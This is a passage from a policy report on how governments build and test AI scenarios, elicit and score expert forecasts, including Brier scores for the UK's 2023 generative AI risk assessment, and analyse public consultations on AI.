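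The replacement is Augmented Growth, which GO-Science added to balance risks with opportunities. GO-Science also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the Knife's Edge, which became Take-Off, and cut that scenario's safety score from 4 to 1. As a result, no scenario in the new set has extremely capable AI that people can control. A department that tests its plan against both Augmented Growth and Take-Off cannot tell whether the plan fails because AI became too capable or because people lost control of it, since the two scenarios differ in both respects.

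Scores from the two sets are not comparable either. A 1 for capability meant systems that only respond to requests in 2023, but in 2026 it means systems that write nearly all code and outperform experts in cybersecurity. GO-Science renamed the Wild West scenario Open Frontier and says it lowered the score from 3 to 1 to represent a slowdown. But because the whole scale has moved up, the systems in Open Frontier are in many ways more capable than those in the Wild West.

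### Putting a policy through two futures

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they ask how a policy would fare in each scenario. They can also test plans against shocks, such as the failure of safety checks that everyone expected to work.

The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. Assuming that AI would be highly capable, it selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. It examined what each selected scenario would mean for patients, staff, the care system and equality, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were believable. This is a reasonable way to study how a health service would cope with powerful AI. The omitted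 scenarios matter too, because a hospital about to sign a long contract for an AI diagnosis tool also has to consider what happens if the tool disappoints.

This example of a stress test uses an invented policy. A ministry offers 100,000 places a year on six-month courses that teach redundant office workers to supervise AI systems. Each place costs £6,000. The questions below follow the grid that GO-Science supplied with the first set of scenarios, and the scenarios come from the second set.

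| Question | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the policy easier or harder? | Few people lose their jobs, and firms need some staff to integrate and audit AI | Firms automate most remote work, while tax revenue falls and welfare costs rise |
| Is it a success in 2030? | A modest one, with a place for everybody who needs it | Mostly a failure, with too few places and too few jobs afterwards |
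| Who gains and who does not? | Junior office staff gain | A few graduates gain, and young people who never got a first job do not qualify |
| What should the ministry change now? | Tie the number of places to vacancies | Add courses in care and manual trades, and prepare income support |

Suppose that in Slow Burn 80,000 office workers lose their jobs each year and all of them take a course, at a total cost of £480 million. If the course raises the share who find comparable work from 50% to 65%, it produces 12,000 extra jobs at £40,000 each. In Transformation Economy, suppose that 800,000 people lose their jobs. The courses have room for only one in eight of them and cost £600 million. GO-Science assumes that only half of displaced workers find new jobs in this scenario, so people who finish the course mostly compete with each other for scarce posts. If the course raises the share who find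 work by only five percentage points, it produces 5,000 extra jobs at £120,000 each.

The ministry can prepare without deciding which future is coming. It can open fewer places, write contracts that let it move money into courses for care work and skilled trades, and announce in advance what would trigger that move. For instance, it might move the money once redundancies among office workers exceed the available places for two quarters in a row. The exercise is useful even if the invented figures are wrong, because the ministry learns which figures it should start collecting.

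### Objections to the scenarios

GO-Science does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, partly because of the deep uncertainty around AI. In 2023 it also objected that numerical forecasts can draw on too narrow a pool of experts and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. Another reason is that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

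Readers will weigh the scenarios even without stated probabilities. A policy that works in four out of five scenarios looks robust, but it will probably fail if the fifth has a 60% chance of coming true. GO-Science also makes some forecasts, for example that the frontier AI market will remain highly concentrated towards 2030. It could give probabilities for single events within the scenarios, such as open-weight models falling 18 months behind the leaders, without giving them for whole scenarios. Forecasters could then score these statements once the date had passed.

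A related complaint is that the scenarios leave out any action by the UK government. GO-Science did this on purpose, because a scenario that already includes a new law is no use for testing that law, though it concedes that government inaction until 2030 is implausible. On the whole this is a good answer, provided nobody quotes the scenarios as forecasts. But the 2026 set does not quite keep to the rule. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so its government must have acted. A team testing whether Britain should push for international standards would find that the scenario already includes them.

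Social effects get less attention than technology and geopolitics. None of the six uncertainties is mainly about loneliness, education or inequality, although the narratives touch on all three. In Slow Burn, for example, many young people depend on AI companions. GO-Science admits the gap and invites departments to fill it. It also says that public trust may be one of the most important influences on adoption. An education ministry can sensibly write its own material about schools, but leaving trust to individual departments makes less sense if it could shape every scenario. In 2023 the members of the public had worried about lost skills and weaker social ties, so GO-Science had evidence that these subjects mattered to people.

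The delay in publishing the first set is harder to defend. In October 2023 the Government Office for Science published short versions of the five scenarios and promised a fuller report "shortly". The full report is dated January 2024 but came out on 28 April 2025, almost a third of the way through the year in which its "turning points" were set. Departments had used the scenarios in the meantime, but outside experts could not examine the full stories or the scores until then, and GO-Science had warned that parts of them might soon be out of date. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report on the update, gives 2023 as the year of publication, which is true only of the short versions.

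### Whether the lowest capability setting still holds

Stress tests depend on the ends of each scale, because a policy that works at both extremes should also work between them. In the 2026 set, AI systems at the lowest capability setting for 2030 support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". They also struggle with long, open-ended tasks and do not learn continuously once in use.

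GO-Science says that even this setting stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Its account of the slow trajectory makes that doubtful for software. In that trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. In February 2026, the best models already succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, or a day and a half of office work. If that length doubled every 4.6 months, the rate the United Nations panel found, it would reach 40 hours, a full working week, by October 2026. The systems in the scenario are more reliable than those of 2026, so the two figures are not quite comparable. But in Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, which leaves about two more years of fast improvement.

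The claim about breakthroughs depends on the word "autonomously". A strict reading excludes any result for which a person chose the problem or checked the answer. A fairer reading includes such results, because we credit human mathematicians with breakthroughs even when others suggested the problem and checked the proof. On the fairer reading, the setting is probably too low for mathematics. A computer can check a proof, and GO-Science explains that developers can train AI more effectively where a machine can verify the answer. Yet it lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts in the middle trajectory, but not in the slow one.

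The lowest setting may still hold in fields where computers can't check the work. A new drug still needs trials on patients, and no program can verify that an industrial strategy is good. Success at long software tasks is also weak evidence of whether a system learns from experience after its release. It would be safer to assume that, even if progress slows, AI in 2030 will make its own discoveries in fields where computers can check the work and will mostly assist people in other fields.

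Slow Burn can still happen after this correction, because skill at software and proofs will not by itself persuade a cautious hospital or a worried insurer to hand decisions to an AI agent. But the correction exposes a gap in the set, since every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that laws, habits or costs could keep adoption low even when capability is high, yet none of its five scenarios describes this. A department that wants to test a policy against that combination will have to join the capability section of Augmented Growth to the adoption section of Slow Burn, then check the other four scores against both.

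## Asking experts for judgements and scoring them later

GO-Science put no probabilities on its scenarios, but a minister dividing a budget between cyber defence and fraud prevention wants to know how likely each problem is. Few questions about generative AI have enough past data to estimate this from, so review teams ask specialists. Expert elicitation means asking them by a set procedure, so that the team can compare and combine their answers. If the experts give the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, anybody can check later how accurate they were.

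### Ways of asking

In an interview, the team can follow up a surprising answer, and experts speak more freely in private. But everyone answers slightly different questions, and the team decides which answers to emphasise. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) consulted more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and charities for *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a study of national security. They found that generative AI "could significantly amplify" digital, physical and political risks. The experts must have differed about how much, but "could" is vague enough to fit all their views.

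Workshops, which GO-Science used for its scenarios, let experts test each other's arguments on the spot, but the most senior or talkative person can sway the group.

A survey puts the same question to everybody, so one badly worded question can spoil hundreds of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 but gave panellists no way to reject all three. It also asked them to predict one another's later verdicts, which is different from asking how likely each outcome is. The institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out the problem.

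In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously and give their reasons, read what the others wrote, and then answer again. Anonymity weakens the influence of rank, and the later rounds let people who misread a definition correct themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, looking ahead to 2030. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The average chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

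These figures are easy to misuse. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so two experts could both answer 20% with very different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of what the panel believes. They warn against combining them into a probability that at least one catastrophe happens, since they did not ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, that probability would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%.

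### Choosing the experts and combining their answers

Commissioners usually choose a panel for its breadth. When the OECD set up its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023, the group had 54 members from government, business, universities and civil society in at least 21 countries, and about a third of them were women (OECD, 2023). A broad panel is less likely to overlook a whole subject, but breadth doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting.

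In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons. The specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

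A larger panel is not always better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between AI forecasting programs and professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind.

The panel's specialisms also affect its priorities. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated severity only for risks in their own fields, but they all chose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth as a concern. Experts from other fields may worry about it too much, or the severity scale may not measure what worries them.

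The team then has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of a successful AI-led attack on a power grid at 10%, 15% and 65%. The mean is 30% and the median, the middle answer, is 15%, so using the mean instead of the median doubles the estimate. If the third expert moves from 65% to 95%, the mean rises to 40% and the median stays at 15%. The median therefore limits the effect of one careless answer, but also that of a lone expert who has seen something the others have missed. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Saeri and colleagues report means, so a few very worried panellists may have raised those figures.

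Readers can't tell from either number that the three experts disagree. The simplest remedy is to print all three answers, or at least the lowest and highest. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Suppose each expert's estimate of a date has a standard deviation of ten years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of ten years. The combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years. A review that printed only a typical expert's own range would make the date look more certain than it is.

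Saeri and colleagues used a stricter test of agreement, declaring a consensus when 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. This is harder to achieve at the top of the scale, where only a 4 or 5 counts, than in the middle, where a 2, 3 or 4 counts. Even so, the panel reached consensus on 81% of its "extremely vulnerable" ratings and only 14% of its "moderately vulnerable" ones. A moderate rating therefore often meant that the experts disagreed, rather than that they all thought the danger was moderate.

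### The OECD survey

To draw up a list of priorities, the OECD began surveying its expert group in August 2023 about 131 items: 43 possible risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. According to the summary of the group's second meeting (OECD, 2024), members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance, considering both the size and the probability of its effects. They also scored "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve if they had the political will. Each member was asked for 262 scores, and some members thought the survey too long for a wider audience.

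The OECD also calculated the variance of the scores to measure disagreement. Suppose ten experts all give one item a 7, while five give another item a 4 and five give it a 10. Both items average 7, but the variance is 0 for the first and 9 for the second. A ministry could act on the first item straight away, but it would want to know why the experts were split on the second before acting on it.

To sketch desirable and undesirable futures, the OECD took the most important fifth of the items and kept those in the top half for actionability. A grave risk that governments can do little about would drop out at this step. Members had asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability does not mean low priority, and it agreed to do so in its reports.

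By June 2024, according to the OECD (2024), the list had become 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and a draft report kept ten of each. The final version, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024), came out that November. Its ten risks include sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power. The OECD's public summary, *AI's potential futures*, lists the risks without scores or variances, so readers cannot tell how much the group agreed about each one.

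Nobody can score the survey later, because "8 out of 10 for importance" has no event or date attached. The scale also mixes probability with harm, so a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster can both get an 8. The OECD planned a separate exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind, in which experts and superforecasters would put probabilities on future developments. Some members had complained in 2023 that the survey had many questions about AI's impact and few about its speed, which most forecasters turned out to misjudge.

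### The probability yardstick

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, released in October 2023 before the Bletchley summit, is much easier to score because it attaches probabilities to many of its claims. It does this using a probability yardstick, a table that matches words to numbers. The paper draws on research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open sources, and leaves out military risks. It does not name its experts, and mentions only one disagreement between them, over whether generative AI is a step towards artificial general intelligence.

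| Term | Range | Middle of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 65% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 97.5% |

Without such a table, one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%. The bands cover 70 of the 100 percentage points, and six five-point gaps keep neighbouring terms apart. If "highly unlikely" ended at 20% and "unlikely" began there, readers might see a real difference between 19% and 21%, which is finer than analysts can judge. However, an analyst who believes the probability is 22% has no term for it. Rounding down gives "highly unlikely", whose band has a midpoint of 15%, and rounding up gives "unlikely", whose midpoint is 30%. There is also no term for an event that is slightly more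 likely than not, because "realistic possibility" stops at 50% and "likely" starts at 55%.

Some of the terms still suggest different probabilities from the ones they stand for. "Realistic possibility" sounds fairly remote but means close to an even chance. "Unlikely" covers probabilities up to 35%, and a department that ignores ten "unlikely" harms should expect about three of them to happen.

### Scoring the UK assessment

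The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast made with complete certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If "unlikely" is taken to mean 30%, a forecast that an event is unlikely scores (0.30 − 0)², or 0.09, if the event does not happen, and (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49, if it does.

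Each claim needs a deadline and a test before we can score it. The assessment uses "by 2025", "to 2025" and "over the next 18 months", which could mean January, April or December 2025. The table below uses the end of December, but all five results would be the same with either earlier date. The tests are stricter than the original wording, which was vague.

| Claim | Stated probability | Test | By the end of 2025 | Brier score |
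|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely (30%) | A model takes over a company network simulated by the AI Security Institute, with no human help | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| Open models become more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (15%) | The best open-weight model overtakes the best closed one in general ability | Did not happen | 0.0225 |
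| The pace of development slows | Unlikely (30%) | Models improve more slowly than in 2023 | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| Developers release larger language models that perform better | Almost certain (97.5%) | A new model beats its developer's previous one and has more parameters | Happened | 0.0006 |
| The need for physical supplies still hinders sophisticated physical attacks that use generative AI | Almost certain (97.5%) | No publicly known attack in which AI removed this obstacle | Happened | 0.0006 |

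The average score is 0.041, far better than the 0.25 from giving every claim a 50% chance. But the claims were fairly easy, because in all five cases the existing situation or trend continued. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave a 90% chance to that outcome each time would have averaged 0.01, which is better than the government's score. The two "almost certain" claims were very unlikely to be wrong. Five claims are also too few to show whether the government's probabilities were well judged. For example, if two independent events each have a 30% chance, there is a 49% chance that neither happens.

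The hacking claim held at the deadline, but only just. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-backed group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign, although people still made the key decisions. In April 2026 a model got through the AI Security Institute's small test network, and by December two models had taken over its hardest one without help. With a deadline one year later, the claim would have scored 0.49 instead of 0.09, and the average for the five claims would have risen to 0.121. A looser test would also have changed the result, because models were already solving individual hacking exercises on their own before the deadline. The claim about open models has lasted better, because the best open-weight models were still some months behind in 2026.

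Much of the rest of the assessment is too vague to score, for several different reasons:

- **The claim cannot be wrong.** Generative AI "could lead to a pollution of the public information ecosystem" is true whether or not it happens. The same goes for saying that synthetic media "risks eroding" public trust.
- **The comparison is unclear.** Criminals "will be less likely" to create novel malware with generative AI, but less likely than what? If we read this as "unlikely", the claim scores 0.09 or 0.49, depending on what counts as novel.
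- **The claim covers too much.** It is "highly likely" that criminals' use of AI will increase the frequency and sophistication of scams, ransomware, voice cloning and five other things. That makes 16 claims, and each needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI.
- **Almost any event would confirm it.** Unanticipated threats will "almost certainly" emerge, so a single threat missing from the document is enough.

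Officials can still use the vague passages to see which harms to think about. But with only a little more work, the passages could have included specific forecasts, such as an 85% chance that British banks would report more voice-cloning fraud in 2025 than in 2023.

### Forecasts that were mostly too slow

The UK assessment did well because it was based on trends continuing, while many forecasters did worse because they expected AI to slow down. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four mathematics and language tests. Superforecasters gave 9.7%. One of these results was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance (a Brier score of 0.95) and specialists 8.6% (0.84).

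The errors all went in the same direction, which is better evidence of bias than low probabilities for events that happened. Low probabilities alone do not prove bias, because a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible results and each gets only a small share. The same forecasters were far too hopeful about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the errors did not reflect general pessimism about technology.

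More recent forecasts show the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's answers from April and May 2026, including forecasts of the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. Two of its writers checked it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

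| Who | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
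| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July, on Todd's figures |
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | AI completes software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| *AI 2027* | Very rapid progress from 2025 | About 75% of the predicted pace by July 2026 |
| Todd and most other forecasters | No large effects on national output or employment yet | Correct |

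LEAP's forecast for the end of the year had almost come true before the survey closed. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and within three weeks a new model reached 3.1 hours. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. The United Nations panel's doubling time of 4.6 months comes from tasks with 50% success. If the same rate applied here, 3.1 hours would become eight in a little over six months, by November 2026. That was probably somewhat too fast, since Todd thought in October that six hours by the end of the year was on track, but extrapolating the trend still seems to have been much more accurate than the experts' forecast.

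The tournament result supports the same conclusion, since individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Such a formula will fail badly when a trend breaks.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. On a trend where scores double, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who assumes linear growth expects 10% to become 12%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. Still, he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

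Someone who forecasts AI's capabilities well may still forecast its effects on society badly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that the technical claims mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

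### What a review can do about slow experts

The UK government's 2023 assessment says that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations", and warns of technological surprise. But it does not say whether the government adjusted any of its probabilities as a result, so a reader cannot tell whether the 30% for automated hacking already allowed for experts' tendency to underestimate progress.

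The right correction depends on the panel and the subject, so it would be a mistake to double the speed of every forecast. *AI 2027* forecast progress that was too fast, while the forecasters who expected little effect on employment so far needed no correction. A review can ask its panel a few questions about the next six months, check the answers, and use the errors to adjust longer forecasts of the same kind. It can also print a simple trend beside each forecast and ask any expert who expects a slowdown to explain what will cause it.

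Even a rough correction can change a decision. Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to prepare banks for a new kind of attack, and its experts expect the attack in 40 months. If the experts are right, the regulator has 16 months to spare. If AI is progressing twice as fast as they assume, the attack will come in 20 months, and the regulator will finish four months late even if it starts today. When a late response would do much more harm than an early one, it makes sense to plan for the early end of the experts' range. For example, LEAP's median expert expects most of the panel to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100. That expert gives a 25% chance of this by 2039, and a government planning its pension system should probably prepare for that date too.

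Asking the panel again helps, but experts may revise their views only slowly. LEAP asked the same question about AI's impact on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Such small changes may be reasonable for a question about 2040. For faster-moving subjects, a review can tie its advice to a measurement instead of a date. For example, it could recommend that banks tighten their checks as soon as a model passes a particular hacking test.

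Reviewers can get a cheap second opinion from AI forecasting programs. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these programs now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But a review mostly needs answers to conditional questions, such as how much fraud would fall if the government required labels on synthetic voices. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers still have to test. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because once the government decides whether to require the labels, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

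Experts' judgements can be scored later only if somebody keeps the records. A review should store each expert's answers with the exact wording of the question, under a code if the expert wants to stay anonymous. The commissioner should name an official to score the answers on a fixed date. Scoring a review like the UK's, with a few dozen dated claims, would take about a week.

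## Consulting the public and industry

Ministries issue calls for evidence to supplement experts' estimates with firsthand knowledge. A bank knows how much it lost to voice-cloning fraud last month, for example, and an illustrator knows which clients have stopped calling. A call for evidence is a public invitation to send written answers to a government's questions. Anybody can reply, so a call can bring in facts and objections that officials hadn't thought of. But because respondents choose whether to take part, their views may not represent those of the public.

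| Consultation | Open for | Written responses | How officials handled them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper on AI regulation, 2023 | 12 weeks | 409, or 359 without duplicates, blanks and spam | Coding by hand | A formal response in February 2024 |
| US inquiry into open-weight models, 2024 | 30 days | 332 | Comments posted online and used in a report | Advice to the president in July 2024 |
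| UK copyright and AI, 2024 to 2025 | 10 weeks | Over 11,500 | A count of preferred options | The government dropped its own preference in March 2026 |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | About 5 weeks | Over 10,000 | Comments posted online | A plan in July 2025 |
| Canada's AI strategy, 2025 | 1 month | Over 11,300 participants | Four language models, checked by people | A summary in February 2026, then a strategy |

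Comparing such figures requires care because governments count different things. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary from Canada's industry ministry, also reports 64,600 responses, each of which is an answer to a single question. The average participant answered fewer than six of the 26 questions.

### Drafting the questions and opening the call

The US inquiry used a careful set of questions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published nine numbered questions with 39 lettered sub-questions in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Many use neutral phrases such as "what, if any, are the risks". Some ask for facts that an agency can use directly, such as the usual delay between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability. But a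 full reply takes 16 hours at 20 minutes for each question and sub-question, and a company can spare that time more easily than a teacher can. NTIA told people that they could answer as few questions as they liked.

Other governments have built more of their own views into their consultation questions. Canada asked how to speed up safe adoption of AI and how to "scale up" Canadian companies, which gave people who wanted less AI no obvious place to say so, though many did anyway. In its copyright consultation, the UK government named its preferred option, an exception that would let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. Declaring the preference was honest, but it also gave opponents something specific to oppose, and the consultation came to resemble a vote.

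A short deadline skews the replies to a consultation, much as it skews the choice of witnesses for an expert report. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa argues that short deadlines are particularly hard on charities, small businesses and people with full workloads. A ministry can partly correct for this by seeking out people it seldom hears from. For the UK white paper, officials held 19 roundtables with 278 people, including sessions on marginalised communities and small businesses.

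The ministry also has to decide whether to publish the replies. NTIA warned that it would generally post every comment unchanged and asked people to leave out confidential information. Publishing the replies lets readers check the agency's summary against the originals, but companies will withhold their most useful confidential information.

### Coding the answers

Officials turn thousands of pages of responses into findings by coding them, which means assigning each answer to one or more themes on a list. They usually read a batch, draft the list from it, have two people code the same answers separately, settle the differences and then code the rest.

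The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) coded the white paper replies by hand and explained its method unusually well. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's formal response, reports that 84 of the 359 usable submissions did not follow the question structure. Officials read them but left them out of the proportions. A figure such as "half of respondents" therefore excludes nearly a quarter of the submissions and everyone who skipped that question.

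DSIT also gave fixed meanings to some of its vaguer terms. "Some" means between a tenth and a fifth of those who answered, and "a small number" means fewer than ten people. Both terms can apply at once, as when nine of the 50 people who answer a question (18%) make the same point.

In Canada, ISED ran the answers through a commercial survey tool and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and human reviewers then checked and refined the results. The summary came out on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's digest, *Insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). That was 94 days after the consultation closed, while DSIT took more than seven months with far fewer replies.

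*We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, an analysis by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, quotes the only published measure of the system's accuracy. ISED said the system had "at least a 90 percent success rate" in sorting responses, but did not explain how it measured success. A 10 percent error rate would mean that about 6,460 answers were put in the wrong category. How much this distorted the results would depend on whether the errors were random or mostly affected one theme.

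Even a true 90% can hide a poor result. Take a theme that human coders find in 100 of 1,000 answers. A model flags 80 answers, 40 of them correctly. It has missed 60 of the 100, yet it agrees with the humans on 900 answers, because most answers do not mention the theme and it correctly leaves them alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

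Two coders who flagged 10% and 8% of the answers at random would agree 83.6% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or 0.39, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement falls when there are many categories, so the Canadian system may have done much better. A table of how many answers the models missed and how many they wrongly included for each theme would show whether it did.

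BetaKit also counted keywords in the published responses, because ISED's summary did not give the number of people who held each view. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%, although the same article later gives 32% for ethical harms. Keyword counts are crude, since someone who writes that privacy fears are exaggerated is counted as worried about privacy. But the similar percentages are more informative than ISED's statement that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for talent.

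A summary can also leave out disagreements. ISED used the same method on 32 reports from its expert task force, and Geist (2026) could compare the reports with the official summary in *An Illusion of Consensus* only because ISED had published them. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. The official summary presented trust and safety as an aim that everybody shared. Geist used ChatGPT and another AI tool to summarise the reports, so his comparison has some of the same weakness. It also cannot show whether the models or the officials played down the differences.

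### Weighing replies that are not a sample

People choose whether to respond to a call for evidence, rather than being selected at random, and those with the most to lose are the most likely to respond. In a country of 50 million adults, for example, 10% might strongly oppose a plan and 90% mildly favour it. If one in 1,000 opponents and one in 50,000 supporters reply, the ministry receives 5,000 replies against the plan and 900 for it. Opponents, who are 10% of adults, then make up 85% of the replies. Doubling the number of replies would not help, because the same people would still be more likely to respond.

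Turnout can be uneven. In the Canadian consultation, only 7.6% of those who gave a location were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. ISED's summary web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, lists information technology at 35% of the sectors represented. That is 645 of the 1,860 people who named a sector, or about 6% of all participants. The web page omits the number of people who named a sector, which is in the full report.

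Organised campaigns make consultation responses less representative of public opinion. Rights holders ran a well-coordinated campaign against the UK copyright proposal, according to law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). Of the roughly 10,000 responses sent through the government's online portal, 88% supported requiring licences in all cases. That figure excludes about 1,500 responses sent by other routes. Including them would put overall support between about 77%, if none agreed, and about 90%, if all did.

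The majority among respondents is therefore not in doubt, but it doesn't show what the public thinks. It does show ministers that people whose income depends on copyright are nearly united and will fight the plan. DSIT had a smaller version of this problem in 2023, when several creative-industry replies to the white paper were identical or very similar, and it counted each one like any other response. A better method is to record a campaign's argument once and state separately how many people signed it.

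Companies rarely need to send large numbers of replies to be heard in a consultation. In the white paper consultation, the largest group of replies came from industry, trade unions and trade associations, and a company that belongs to three associations can have its view reported four times. Officials also tend to quote well-known companies. In the foreword to the government's response, the minister wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the UK's approach. The same document records that a majority of those who answered one question doubted that existing law would allocate responsibility for AI fairly. As with the industry evidence in the Vallance review, officials need to check the data behind a company's claims and separate those claims from its preferences.

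Bell and colleagues foresaw in March 2023 that AI would write submissions to government. An American student, Max Weiss, had already shown in 2019 that this could work by using an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a health programme in Idaho. These made up more than half of the comments the website received. People asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance, and Weiss then withdrew his comments. Officials can spot a campaign that copies one letter, but a modern model can write 1,000 letters with no sentences in common.

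Software that claims to detect AI text is a poor defence against fake responses, since people may use a chatbot to tidy up a genuine complaint. Officials can instead contact a random sample of 100 respondents to check that they sent their replies. If 20 of them did not, roughly a fifth of all replies are suspect. The safest protection is to judge responses by their evidence rather than their number, so that a thousand fake letters with no new facts do not affect the outcome.

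### Publishing what changed

A useful response to a consultation sets out what people wrote, what the government decided and why. DSIT summarised the answers to each group of questions beside the government's reply, so readers can compare the two.

| Subject | What respondents told DSIT | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
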